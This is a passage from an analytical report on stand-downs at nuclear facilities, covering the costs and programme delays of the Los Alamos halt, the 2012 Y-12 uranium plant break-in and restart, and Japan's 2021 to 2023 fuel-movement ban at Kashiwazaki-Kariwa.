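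Neither estimate includes the cost of fixing the 3,047 problems left for later, or the future cost of delayed programmes. NNSA replied that its upper bound was high enough to cover these costs. That may be true, but nobody could check it, and GAO concluded that the total was impossible to calculate.

Both figures also consist largely of wages that the government would have paid anyway, so they are better understood as the cost of the work that did not get done. The laboratory cost about $2 billion a year to run, so $121 million would cover about three weeks of its operation and $370 million nearly ten.

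In March 2006 NNSA told Los Alamos and its six other main contractor-run sites to set up separate cost codes whenever they stop programme work, as GAO had recommended.

### The disputed $14.3 million

The government paid for nearly all of the halt. In April 2005 the site manager judged the length of the halt reasonable and described it as probably noteworthy for its efficiency. GAO thought the decision to pay was sound, partly because NNSA officials had taken part in all the main decisions. Those officials would have found it awkward to call the spending unreasonable afterwards.

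The site manager objected to $14.3 million in costs. Of this, $8 million was staff pay for the first two days of the halt, and $6.3 million was small subcontractors' claims and other extra costs. The university replied that its employees had done useful work on those days and that federal officials had known about everything. The two sides were still negotiating when GAO reported in November 2005. Even if the university lost on every item, it would bear less than an eighth of the laboratory's estimate of the halt's cost.

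### What happened to the programmes

Nuclear weapons work lost the most time, because it depended on the high-risk facilities that reopened last. Computer simulation of weapons stopped for two months. The laboratory's supercomputers stayed on and scientists at Livermore could use them, but Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September. The simulation programme missed three of its 13 milestones for fiscal 2004 but completed them by March 2005, with staff regularly working overtime. It used the halt to finish an overdue review of its software quality.

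Managers kept most final deadlines by using up spare time in the schedules. The programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, finished its final design review three months late but was still due to produce the first warhead by September 2007. The team making plutonium cores, or pits, for the W88 warhead planned to fit 12 months of production into ten, and one of its important nuclear tests slipped by at least six months. The only major delivery date that moved was for the second half of a large X-ray machine for photographing hydrotests. It slipped six months to March 2008, and by January 2008 delivery was expected in May.

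These schedules would have left hardly any time to change a design or test again if a test had given an unexpected result. The risky schedules seem to have worked at least for the pits, since the laboratory delivered the first W88 pits for the stockpile in fiscal 2007.

The halt also disrupted sites that had done nothing wrong. Sandia makes neutron generators, which every nuclear weapon needs and which wear out. It relied on Los Alamos for a part called a target, and Los Alamos could not supply any until April 2005. Sandia used up a 60-day stock, trained technicians in other tasks and built dummy generators to keep the machines in order. It fell 300 generators short of its plan. At $75,000 each, that was $22.5 million of delayed production, but the money was not necessarily lost, since Sandia hoped to catch up by 2009 with four extra workers.

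The halt, ordered partly for safety, delayed a safety programme at Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The plant was analysing what could go wrong in that process and had to exchange the analysis with Los Alamos on classified removable electronic media (CREM). The analysis for two weapons finished about three and six months late, and Pantex needed an exception from federal nuclear safety rules in the meantime.

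Civilian and international work suffered in smaller ways. The laboratory's high-field magnet centre lost at least 135 magnet days (a magnet day is one magnet out of use for one day). The laboratory flew visiting researchers home and cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it. NNSA estimated that delays to a planned plant for dismantling surplus pits cost $14 million. When a manufacturer recalled a part used in satellite sensors, the Air Force could not discuss the problem with the Los Alamos engineers who had built the sensors.

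Users of the Critical Experiments Facility would have faced delays even without the laboratory-wide stand-down, because the facility had closed a week earlier and had still not restarted its main machines in late 2005.

Managers at the laboratory and NNSA said that almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of fiscal 2005, in September. They had an interest in saying so, but Navy and Air Force officials also told GAO that the main warhead dates still held. The quick recovery suggests that the lasting damage was smaller than either cost estimate implies. It also reflects how much important work had continued under the exceptions.

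### Fewer disks in fewer places

The clearest security gain was tighter control of the disks. During the halt, the laboratory cut its tracked CREM from about 35,000 pieces to 20,000. It moved the rest to 20 central libraries run by security specialists, who counted the contents every day until NNSA allowed a weekly count in February 2005. With fewer people holding fewer items, staff had less to lose and could discover a missing item sooner.

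But the laboratory had been cutting its stock before the halt and continued afterwards. A second GAO report, *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (June 2008), gives a peak of 87,000 pieces in 2003 and about 4,300 in March 2008. About 63% of the reduction came before the halt and 18% during it, so most of it happened while the laboratory was open. The halt may still have sped up the reduction, and it led to the central libraries.

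Reducing the number of disks also shifted some of the risk to the laboratory's classified network, because staff copied the contents of many disks there before destroying them. A network can't be misplaced like a disk, but someone who breaks into it can reach far more secrets than one disk holds. Laboratory officials acknowledged this and said they were controlling access to the network.

### Accidents after the restart

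Safety failures continued even before the halt had formally ended. In March 2005 several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off protective equipment in a contaminated area. The acid-fume accident that an employee failed to report for seven weeks happened in June. In July a worker opened a contaminated package and got radioactive material on himself and his clothes. Nobody noticed for 11 days, by which time he had spread it to his home and to relatives' houses in Kansas and Colorado.

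Ten months of reviews left a known and important safety problem largely unsolved. In May 2004, before the halt, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, warned that many of the laboratory's high-risk facilities were operating with out-of-date safety documents, which set out the hazards and the controls against them. Four had not updated theirs for five to eight years. In November 2007, only two of the laboratory's 19 nuclear facilities had documents that met the rules, according to GAO. This comparison is a better test of whether the laboratory had become safer than the accidents, which were few and which people may have become more likely to report.

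The figures for the whole period do not show whether the halt helped. From October 2002 to June 2007, the laboratory reported 57 incidents that compromised or may have compromised classified information, 37 of them in the department's most serious category. It also had 23 accidents serious enough to investigate. Laboratory officials said that security incidents had fallen since fiscal 2006, but GAO replied that this was too short a time to establish a trend.

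In 2007 Michael Kane, a senior NNSA official, argued that the laboratories' safety record was "favorably impressive" given the number of employees and the danger of the work, according to Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007). Raw counts of accidents don't account for either factor, so his objection to them is fair. But GAO found that NNSA could not tell whether its safety improvements were working, partly because it rarely measured their results. The agency therefore could not show that the halt had made the laboratory safer.

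### The thumb drive of 2006

In October 2006 police searched the home of a subcontractor's employee in Los Alamos and found classified documents and a USB thumb drive holding classified information. The employee had a security clearance and had taken the material from a highly classified part of the laboratory.

The breach exposed a gap in the CREM reforms. Even a perfect inventory could show only that a registered disk was missing, not that someone had copied secrets onto an unregistered drive. To prevent such copying, the laboratory had to stop its classified computers from writing to unregistered drives. By June 2008 it was removing the functions that let people create or copy removable media. The 1999 barriers between computers had a similar weakness, and the 2004 halt had given the laboratory another chance to fix it.

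In July 2007 the department proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, the largest since its enforcement programme began in 1996. It also penalised Los Alamos National Security $300,000. This consortium, which included the university and the engineering company Bechtel, had taken over the laboratory from the university in June 2006. The department had decided to open the contract to competition in 2003, before the halt, so the halt did not cause the change of contractor.

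This time the government let the laboratory keep working. The Energy Secretary issued a compliance order that required the consortium to correct specific faults by December 2008, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day if it failed. The threat of fines put pressure on the consortium, but GAO pointed out that this pressure would end with the deadline.

The consortium's fees gave it mixed incentives. In fiscal 2007 it earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million available for meeting specific security targets, even though the breach had come to light that year. Those targets mostly rewarded following existing rules. But NNSA cited the breach in denying the consortium 65% of a separate fee of more than $10 million for overall leadership, a loss many times larger than its fine.

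### How many of the concerns did the laboratory resolve?

Under the restart rules, the laboratory had to deal with the 430 urgent concerns before the affected work could resume. When the halt ended in May 2005, staff were still working on many of the other 3,047 as part of a wider efficiency plan. In January 2008 GAO repeated that the halt had turned up more than 3,400 problems but did not say how many had been resolved, and no public count of those resolved has surfaced.

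Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the laboratory had trouble showing that its repairs worked. In fiscal 2007, the department's independent inspectors found that some of the laboratory's plans for correcting security faults lacked the required risk assessments. A year later, they found that some plans still did not properly identify the causes of the faults. The laboratory also missed its 2007 target for completing such corrections on time. According to GAO, officials from the department, NNSA and the laboratory all agreed that the laboratory had repeatedly failed to sustain security improvements.

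In 2005 laboratory officials said the problem was a long-standing attitude that safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary, rather than a shortage of rules. The individual meetings and required reading in the restart reflected that view. But when the laboratory later analysed past findings on information and computer security, it traced 76% of them to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls. Attitudes may still have caused many accidents, but asking employees to commit to the rules would not fix inadequate rules.

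Outside oversight was also limited. In October 2007, NNSA's site office had 13 security staff, which its officials said was enough to cover 15% of the laboratory's facilities.

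## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for American nuclear weapons and stores weapons-grade uranium. Like Los Alamos, it belongs to NNSA and is run by a contractor. In 2012 the contractor was B&W Y-12, a partnership of Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, and another company, WSI Oak Ridge, supplied the guards. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the plant planned to spend about $150 million on security that fiscal year and had long been considered one of the most secure sites in the country.

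At about 4.30 on the morning of Saturday 28 July, three peace activists entered the site. The Arms Control Association identifies them as Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They got through an outer fence, which had no sensors, and cut three more fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, where the plant keeps most of its enriched uranium. They splashed blood on the building, painted slogans and beat on the outside wall with a hammer, but did not get inside.

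Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told a House hearing in September 2012 that guards should have arrived within a minute or two of the first alarms, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). It is unclear how long they took. The Arms Control Association says the intrusion lasted more than two hours, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Unprecedented security breach at the key U.S. HEU storage facility* (2012) notes conflicting accounts. Officials would not discuss the timing in public.

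The alarms went off, but the guards handled them badly. An officer inside the building checked the fences with a camera that could turn and zoom, although the rules required a fixed one, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing. The camera showed the trespassers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived unannounced in the dark. The first guard to drive to the scene told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks.

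### Who stopped the work, and who restarted it

Nuclear operations stopped on Wednesday 1 August, after B&W and NNSA had reviewed the plant's security and found that staff had violated procedures. *Nuclear operations halted at Y-12 National Security Complex* (Huotari, 2012) quotes an NNSA spokesman as saying that B&W had "decided it was prudent to stand down operations". *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending August 3, 2012*, by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's site representative (Rauch, 2012), also attributes the halt to B&W's general manager. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that federal officials nevertheless counted the suspension among the steps they had taken themselves. As at Los Alamos, the contractor gave the order, but the government took part in the review behind it and had to agree to the restart.

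The halt covered all work with fissile material, including refurbishing and dismantling weapon parts, storing material and moving it around the plant. The one exception was that workers had to move the uranium still out in the plant into vaults. NNSA expected the halt to end the following week, but it lasted a few days longer.

The general manager wrote the restart conditions himself. *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending August 10, 2012* (Rauch, 2012) says his plan called for training in how to run operations properly before work resumed, and closer supervision afterwards. On 14 August the manager of NNSA's production office approved his request to resume what they called interim monitored operations. Work restarted in phases from 15 August, two weeks after it had stopped. *Nuclear operations resume at Y-12 under greater federal oversight* (Huotari, 2012) reports that NNSA cited the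 completion of security training and "numerous improvements in security" as its reasons.

The federal manager was the only check on the contractor's judgement that it was ready. His office had replaced the separate site offices at Y-12 and the Pantex weapons plant on 18 June, less than six weeks before the break-in, according to an NNSA letter (2012).

He also had doubts about the rest of the plant. Just before approving the restart, he sent B&W a memo about complacency, inattention to detail and gaps between what managers expected and what workers did (Rauch, 2012, *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending August 17, 2012*). He asked B&W to check whether other hazardous operations had the same problems. B&W began by checking seven systems while the plant was running (Rauch, 2012, *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending August 31, 2012*).

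None of the main reviews had reported by the time work resumed.

| Review | Results | Days after restart |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's inquiry into the break-in | 29 August | 14 |
| Security inspection by the department's independent inspectors | 28 September | 44 |
| B&W's review of seven other systems | Due 22 October | 68 |

### Repairs that fitted into two weeks

The quickest improvement was in physical security, because once the uranium was in vaults, an intruder had fewer places to find it and more barriers to get through.

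All staff took extra security training, and the guards also took extra tactical training. This was a sensible response to some of the mistakes that night, such as using the wrong kind of camera or dispatching guards by mobile phone when the rules required encrypted radio. Guards can learn these rules quickly, but following them during an incident at 4.30 in the morning is harder.

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical equipment within 24 hours of the break-in and began repairing them. It also took steps to reduce false alarms and started adding barriers around the uranium store. Poneman told Congress that operations had stayed suspended until the retraining and repairs were complete. But one camera had broken again within days of its repair, and on 29 August, two weeks after the restart, the inspector general's first recommendation was still to verify that all critical security equipment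 worked.

Personnel also changed quickly. The plant manager and the chief operating officer retired 12 days after the break-in, and B&W's security operation lost six senior executives. The former head of security at Pantex came to lead the reforms. The guard who first reached the activists was dismissed in a letter dated 10 August. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, from POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, complains that he was the only person held accountable and says he had apprehended the intruders. The inspector general's account is much less favorable to him. But the guard had not caused the broken cameras or the constant false alarms, so POGO was right to look for responsibility higher up.

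### Problems that needed longer

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists came through had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of critical, so repairs could wait. The department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, and Pantex classed its cameras as critical. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first said that critical repairs should take five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal.

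The repair backlog got worse because maintenance workers also had to install equipment for an $85 million programme of security upgrades, and managers had not hired more people to do it. A burst of repairs could clear the list of broken cameras, but the list would grow again unless the plant changed its priorities or added workers.

Another security feature was broken, and nobody knew for how long, because routine tests checked only whether the device was sending a signal. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that the device, if working, would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone.

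When equipment failed, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, usually sending a guard to look. Federal officials at the site believed that they could not make B&W repair a device while such a measure was in place. One admitted that these temporary measures could become permanent to save money. Despite this reliance on guards, NNSA told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, and WSI responded by ending nightly patrols inside buildings and running fewer roving patrols. WSI also planned to cut 70 guards but dropped the plan because of the break-in.

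Broken cameras added to the guards' workload, and false alarms, many of them caused by animals, made them less attentive. Inspector General Gregory Friedman told Congress that the guards had become somewhat numb to the alarms. After a sensor is fixed, which may take a day, guards who have learned to ignore it need much longer to trust it again.

Responsibility for security was also split between two contractors, with B&W running the cameras and alarms and WSI running the guards under separate contracts with NNSA. WSI had raised many concerns about the security upgrades and sometimes recommended delaying them. B&W's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait, and could not say how many B&W had addressed by the time of the break-in. During the halt, NNSA made WSI a subcontractor of B&W, which put the guards and equipment under one manager. The people who had disagreed about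 the upgrades still had to resolve their disagreements.

Federal oversight was the weakest part of the system. NNSA had given Y-12 high marks for security based on reports from its site office, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Friedman (2013), in *Nuclear Security*, quotes federal site officials who called their approach "eyes on, hands off". He found that after at least five years of effort, NNSA still had no fully working system for checking contractors' claims. At the September hearing, Representative Marsha Blackburn cited a Washington Post report that investigators had found broken cameras and poorly trained guards at Y-12 in 2010. If so, the department had two years' warning but did not act on it.

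### The test in the patrol car

The department's independent inspectors, still led by Glenn Podonsky, began their inspection on 27 August. Two nights later, an inspector riding with a guard supervisor found a copy of a security knowledge test in the patrol car. The guards were due to take the test the next day, and other copies were already circulating with the answers.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2012) traces how the test leaked. The inspectors had sent a draft to B&W and NNSA's local office so they could check its accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a WSI manager, who passed it to two officers. One of them emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid, warning that "it would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". Some captains sent it further down the ranks.

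WSI's staff all denied intending to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but doubted their testimony, partly because the document was plainly labelled as a test. The inspectors rewrote the test, so the leak did not spoil the results. NNSA blamed a contractor official for abusing the trust placed in him. The inspector general thought the problem extended beyond him, because a federal security official at Y-12 had received the draft but believed that commenting on it was not his job, which left the contractor to review a test of its own guards.

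Eight years earlier, Friedman had disclosed that Y-12's guards had for years received advance notice of mock attacks and repositioned themselves to do well, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Cheating on Energy Department guard force tests was widespread*. The retraining of August 2012 had evidently not ended the guards' habit of treating a test as something to pass.

### Contracts and costs

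NNSA wrote to B&W demanding to know why it should not terminate the company's contract. Huotari (2012), in *NNSA changes security contract competition, including at Y-12*, reported on 13 August that NNSA had also withdrawn the guard services at Y-12 and Pantex from a wider competition for a combined security contract. After the test leak, B&W gave WSI formal notice to correct its failings.

By March 2013, WSI had lost its contract and the government had chosen a new company to run Y-12, according to *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman* (2013). The new contract covered both Y-12 and Pantex and included the guards, though a protest to GAO had put the award on hold. These consequences were more serious for the contractors than those of the halt, and they came while the plant was operating.

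There appears to be no public estimate of the halt's cost. The halt does not seem to have delayed the Navy's warheads. Y-12 refurbishes the thermonuclear stage of the W76 warhead, and Oak Ridge Today reported that NNSA delivered every unit scheduled for fiscal 2012, which ended six weeks after the restart. These deliveries are only weak evidence about lost work at Y-12, because several other plants contribute to the warhead and some of the parts may have been finished before August. When the halt began, NNSA was examining its effect on fuel for naval reactors.

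### Was two weeks long enough?

The case for a short halt is that stopping work did little to protect most of the enriched uranium, which was in the store and needed guards whether or not the plant was operating. Stopping operations mainly reduced the amount of material outside the vaults. Once B&W had secured that material and dealt with the most obvious failures, each further day of halt added little protection against another break-in. NNSA reformed its oversight and replaced its contractors with the plant open. The much longer staged restart at Los Alamos had not fixed that laboratory's deeper problems.

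The argument against the restart is that B&W resumed work before anyone independent had tested whether the guards were ready. The federal manager accepted closer supervision as a safeguard while the investigations continued, but supervision was another compensatory measure, and overreliance on such measures had helped the activists get in. The reopening also reduced the pressure on B&W to finish its repairs.

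On balance, the length of the halt was reasonable, but the restart conditions were too weak. Before the restart, NNSA could have asked Podonsky's inspectors to run a few unannounced tests of the guards and the alarms, the two things that had failed most clearly on 28 July. These tests would probably have taken days. Waiting for the full inspection was unnecessary and would have kept the plant closed for more than six extra weeks.

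Waiting to resume work until every cause was fixed would have been impractical. An Air Force general's review for NNSA found that the agency's way of assessing security was biased against criticism, a problem no contractor could fix by stopping work. According to an audit quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, three years after the break-in Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades but still lacked a comprehensive plan for integrating its security and access systems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) notes that in June 2004 the inspector general had recommended that the department develop one.

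## Japan's ban on operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 to 2023

On 14 April 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) ordered the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) not to move nuclear fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station. A reactor cannot run until workers load fuel into its core, so the order ruled out operation for the two years and eight months it was in force.

Unlike the American weapons sites, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa belongs to its operator, TEPCO, which runs it under a licence. It is in Niigata Prefecture, has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear power station in the world. TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. None of the reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was running when the order came, and all their fuel was in storage pools.

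### The borrowed card and the broken detectors

On 20 September 2020, a TEPCO employee entered the central control room with a colleague's identity card. At some point, staff had re-linked the identity data to the card. NRA chairman Toyoshi Fuketa later wanted to know how often the system produced errors, because frequent errors might have made re-linking a routine fix.

According to the NRA secretariat's *Additional Inspection of Physical Protection at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2024), nobody stopped him because staff assumed that TEPCO employed no bad people, and because contractors were reluctant to challenge the TEPCO employees they worked alongside.

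The more serious failure involved the equipment that detects intruders. In January 2021 TEPCO told the regulator that a contractor had accidentally damaged some of it, and by mid-February the company had found more malfunctions, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 15 places had been open to unauthorised entry since March 2020 because both the detectors and the backups were defective. TEPCO's records also showed faults between January 2018 and March 2020. The faults may have started earlier, since Fuketa understood that his staff had told the company to start looking from January 2018.

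When a detector broke, Japanese rules required the operator to put an effective substitute in place, such as extra guards, but did not require it to report each failure. TEPCO had not provided effective substitutes. A journalist told Fuketa that the plant's manager had called the inadequate substitutes customary, and asked why inspectors had never noticed. Fuketa replied that inspectors checked the system as a whole and not every device. He denied that they had overlooked anything, which is hard to accept if the practice was customary.

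### How the NRA graded the failures

The NRA colour-codes each inspection finding at a power reactor by its effect on safety or security, rising from green through white and yellow to red. It rated the card incident white and the detector failure red, its first red rating. Fuketa called it probably the most serious case inspectors had found since the NRA was established.

The colours place each plant in one of five categories. In Category 1, the normal state, the NRA expects the operator to correct its own problems. The white finding moved Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to Category 2, and the red one to Category 4, which covers long-lasting or serious deterioration. A Category 4 plant gets much heavier inspection but may still run. The rules forbid operation only in Category 5, when the NRA no longer has reasonable confidence in the operator, so the NRA needed a separate order to stop Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

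### Why the regulator froze the fuel

The NRA's five commissioners chose the form of the order at a public meeting on 24 March. The secretariat's *Regulatory Measures for the Partial Loss of Physical Protection Functions* (2021) set out their options under the Reactor Regulation Act.

| Option | Procedure required | Fuketa's view |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the reactor permit, or suspend operation for up to a year | Public hearing | Too early to revoke; a suspension would have no effect on a plant already stopped |
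| Order corrective measures for protecting nuclear material | Written chance to respond | The best fit |
| Order changes to the plant's safety rules | Written chance to respond | No evidence yet of what to change |
| Order changes to its security rules | Written chance to respond | No evidence yet of what to change |
| Order the dismissal of the security manager | Public hearing | Little practical effect |

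An operating suspension was also capped at one year, so it might have expired before the inspectors finished, whereas a corrective order could last until TEPCO met a condition.

Fuketa argued for banning fuel movements because fuel is more exposed while workers are moving it, and spreading it around the site gives guards more places to defend. At a press conference, he said that to protect someone, you can hire more bodyguards or ask the person to stay at home, and that staying at home works at once (NRA, 2021). The ban also had the advantage that the NRA could impose it before knowing what was wrong with the plant's security.

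TEPCO had already repaired the detectors, and the NRA acknowledged in its order that the company had corrected the breaches. But the commissioners were worried about whatever had allowed the faults to last so long. According to the NRA's minutes, Commissioner Nobuhiko Ban compared the repairs to first aid that had relieved the symptoms without curing the patient.

The security argument for the ban is sound but weak. The fuel was sitting in pools, and without the ban TEPCO would have moved it mainly to start a reactor. The ban also covered shipments of spent fuel off the site, which would have left slightly less to guard, as Fuketa admitted. He insisted that the order was not a penalty, but he also said that TEPCO was, in a sense, not qualified to move fuel until it had shown a proper attitude to security. The order is easier to justify as a judgement that the company was not yet fit to operate.

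The NRA's *Order under Article 43-3-23, Paragraph 2 of the Reactor Regulation Act* (2021) barred TEPCO from moving fuel until the NRA notified it that the plant had returned to Category 1. The order exempted movements for international safeguards inspections, which check that nobody has diverted nuclear material, and movements that another law required. TEPCO had three months to ask for a review and six months to sue, but it had already told the NRA in a letter, which the NRA's timeline dates to 7 April, that it did not object.

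All other work could continue during the ban. TEPCO continued its safety upgrades, in which it planned to invest ¥410 billion and which included a sea wall, additional cooling systems and filtered vents. The NRA could still discuss the design of a backup facility meant to keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, though Fuketa doubted that the NRA would reach a decision while TEPCO's attitude to security was in question.

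The ban was the second time the NRA had used this power for a breach of the Act. In 2013 it had effectively barred the restart of Monju, a prototype reactor whose operator had failed to inspect nearly 10,000 devices. No commercially operated plant in Japan had received such an order before, according to Flin (2021) in *TEPCO banned from restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant over safety flaws*.

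### An inspection twice as long as planned

The NRA expected the inspection to take about 2,000 person-hours. It took 4,268, spread over three phases, and the commissioners discussed it at 40 meetings.

| Phase | Dates | What inspectors did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | April to September 2021 | Interviewed staff and managers, read documents | Causes in both equipment and organisation |
| II | October 2021 to April 2023 | Checked TEPCO's repairs against 27 criteria | 23 met, four problems left |
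| III | May to December 2023 | Followed up the four problems | All four resolved |

In the first phase, the inspectors found that TEPCO had saved money on maintaining old equipment at a site exposed to harsh weather, so the equipment often broke down. Senior managers had treated security as a matter for specialists and did not know what was happening at the plant. A habit of putting reactor operators first also discouraged guards from being strict with them.

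In the second phase, the inspectors first compared Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with other nuclear plants and concluded that the trouble was peculiar to it. They also examined TEPCO's cost-cutting programme, under which the company had switched from leasing its security equipment to buying it, without properly assessing the consequences. They checked six safety projects under the same programme and found no improper cost-cutting.

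TEPCO's own account of the causes was incomplete. The company had not investigated the technical reasons the detectors failed. It had looked for weaknesses at headquarters, among the plant's leaders and in the security department, but not among ordinary plant workers. It had also failed to apply the lessons of an earlier case at its Fukushima Daini plant, where staff had stopped the alarms on intrusion detectors.

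The 27 criteria date from September 2022, about 17 months after the order. Thirteen concerned equipment, such as whether TEPCO had protected the detectors from snow, sand and salt. Another 13 concerned management and working habits, and the last was whether the improvements would endure. Until then, TEPCO knew it had to return to Category 1 but did not know in any detail what that required. Fuketa had warned at the outset that he could not yet define the requirements. This uncertainty was a real burden on the company, though criteria fixed in April 2021 would have been little more than guesses.

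The four problems left in spring 2023 were these:

- TEPCO had no special arrangements for watching the perimeter in storms, and it had missed its target for reducing false alarms.
- Staff were supposed to pause and assess the effects of any change before making it, but in some cases they had not.
- The daily meeting on security faults was dull when many members sent deputies, and people did not report enough of what they noticed.
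- The company's own observers of staff behaviour were not security experts, and managers did not always hear what they had found.

Three of the four concerned how people worked. Replacing equipment had taken money and time, but it was the easier part.

In the third phase, inspectors attended 15 bad-weather drills, including simulations of heavy snow, and then visited during eight real storms. They confirmed that the plant called in more guards when strong winds set off false alarms. Y-12 had reopened after two weeks without a comparable test of its guards.

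### How inspectors judged an attitude

Fuketa had said in 2021 that it would be difficult to decide when TEPCO had improved, because attitudes, awareness and culture cannot be quantified. The inspectors used surveys and interviews, and spent 1,576 hours, 37% of the total, watching how people behaved.

The surveys were probably the weakest evidence. They showed that respondents were highly aware of security, but everyone at the plant knew which answers would help it reopen. The interviews were more informative because they produced complaints as well as praise. Some contractors told inspectors that senior TEPCO managers now visited the site and responded quickly, while others said the company had neither acted on their suggestions nor reported back about them.

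Inspectors checked whether guards still showed TEPCO staff the deference that had helped the employee with the borrowed card. They found that guards dealt as firmly with TEPCO's own staff as with contractors. People tend to behave better when a regulator is nearby, and even long observation does not entirely remove that problem. But the inspectors observed the plant for many months and could compare what they saw with records from its normal work. Those records included reports of security faults from contractors, who had not filed such reports before.

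The NRA also wanted to know whether TEPCO would notice a decline on its own. The company set up a monitoring office that watched staff, assessed the plant's security culture and reported directly to the president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa. Inspectors sat in when the office reported to him to see whether he gave instructions and whether anyone carried them out. This was sensible to test because the regulator could not keep up such heavy inspections indefinitely.

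### The lifting of the order

In December 2023 the new chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, and Commissioner Ban toured the plant, and the commissioners then questioned Kobayakawa in Tokyo. On 27 December they returned the plant to Category 1, and from that day TEPCO could move fuel again.

The visit and the conversation added little to the inspectors' evidence, because any company president in that position would promise to keep improving. The NRA was also not fully confident. Its *Change of Inspection Category for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2023) quotes the inspectors' finding that the system for sustaining improvements was in place and "taking root" (定着しつつある), which is weaker than "had taken root". The NRA therefore kept three matters under special watch: monitoring in bad weather, the daily meeting and the new monitoring office. All three had been among the unresolved problems seven months earlier.

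On the same day, the commissioners reaffirmed their 2017 finding that TEPCO was fit to run the plant. They had asked whether the security failures pointed to similar faults in reactor safety. Inspectors had made six safety findings at the plant since April 2020, all rated green, and ten safety projects showed no sign that the company had put savings ahead of safety.

In *Protest against Lifting the Fuel Movement Ban* (2024), the Niigata Women's Association on Life and Nuclear Power, a citizens' group, demanded that the NRA restore the ban. TEPCO had promised in 2017 to put safety ahead of economy, and the group argued that cutting costs on detectors broke that promise. The NRA had told the group that the promise did not apply because this was a security case. The group had a point, since NRA inspectors had confirmed improper cost-cutting in security, and a power station that an intruder can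 enter is not safe in any ordinary sense. But its argument concerned whether TEPCO deserved its licence, and did not show that the detectors or the guards were still inadequate in December 2023.

### Unit 6 starts, stops and starts again

After the order was lifted, TEPCO still needed local governments' consent before starting a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms nuclear security improvements at Japanese plant*. By convention, Japanese operators do not restart reactors without this consent, even if the regulator has approved the restart.

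Niigata Prefecture eventually agreed to the restart on condition that the national government further improve safety, although surveys showed that residents were divided. TEPCO started unit 6 on 21 January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months out of use, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6 Reactor*. It was the first reactor TEPCO had restarted since the Fukushima accident.

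MeteoWeb's *New attempt to restart the world's largest nuclear plant* (2026) reported that TEPCO detected a malfunction a day later and shut the reactor down again. It was running again by 10 February, and News On Japan's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant Restarted* gave 18 March as the planned start of commercial operation. TEPCO missed that date as well, after an alarm indicated an electrical leak from a generator and the company stopped producing power to look for the cause. 24 Chasa's *Commercial start of unit 6 at the world's largest nuclear plant postponed* reported Kobayakawa as saying that TEPCO would stop if it had any concerns at all.

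In June 2026, Yamaguchi reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the plant was operating again. She also found a constraint unrelated to security. The spent-fuel pool at unit 6 was 88% full, and the plant's manager warned that power generation would eventually stall without a plan for the fuel.

TEPCO had meant to start Unit 7 first, but it is still offline. In November, Haberler's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor 7 to be delayed by more than a year* (2026) reported that its start would be delayed by over a year because TEPCO was behind schedule in building the anti-terrorism facility.

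The known faults since the restart have been technical, but in November 2025, shortly before the restart, news reports revealed that TEPCO staff had mishandled confidential documents about anti-terrorism measures at the plant. There may be other security failures that the public has not heard of. Fuketa explained in 2021 that the NRA discloses less about more serious security weaknesses, and that in an extreme case it would not even name the plant.

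### How much of the delay did the order cause?

Unit 6 was out of use for about 166 months, and the order was in force for about a fifth of that time.

| Period | Months | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 to September 2013 | 18 | National shutdown after Fukushima, before TEPCO applied to restart |
| September 2013 to December 2017 | 51 | NRA's review under the new safety standards |
| December 2017 to April 2021 | 40 | Further approvals, safety construction, local consent |
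| April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 | The order, alongside construction and local consent |
| December 2023 to January 2026 | 25 | Local consent and preparations to start |

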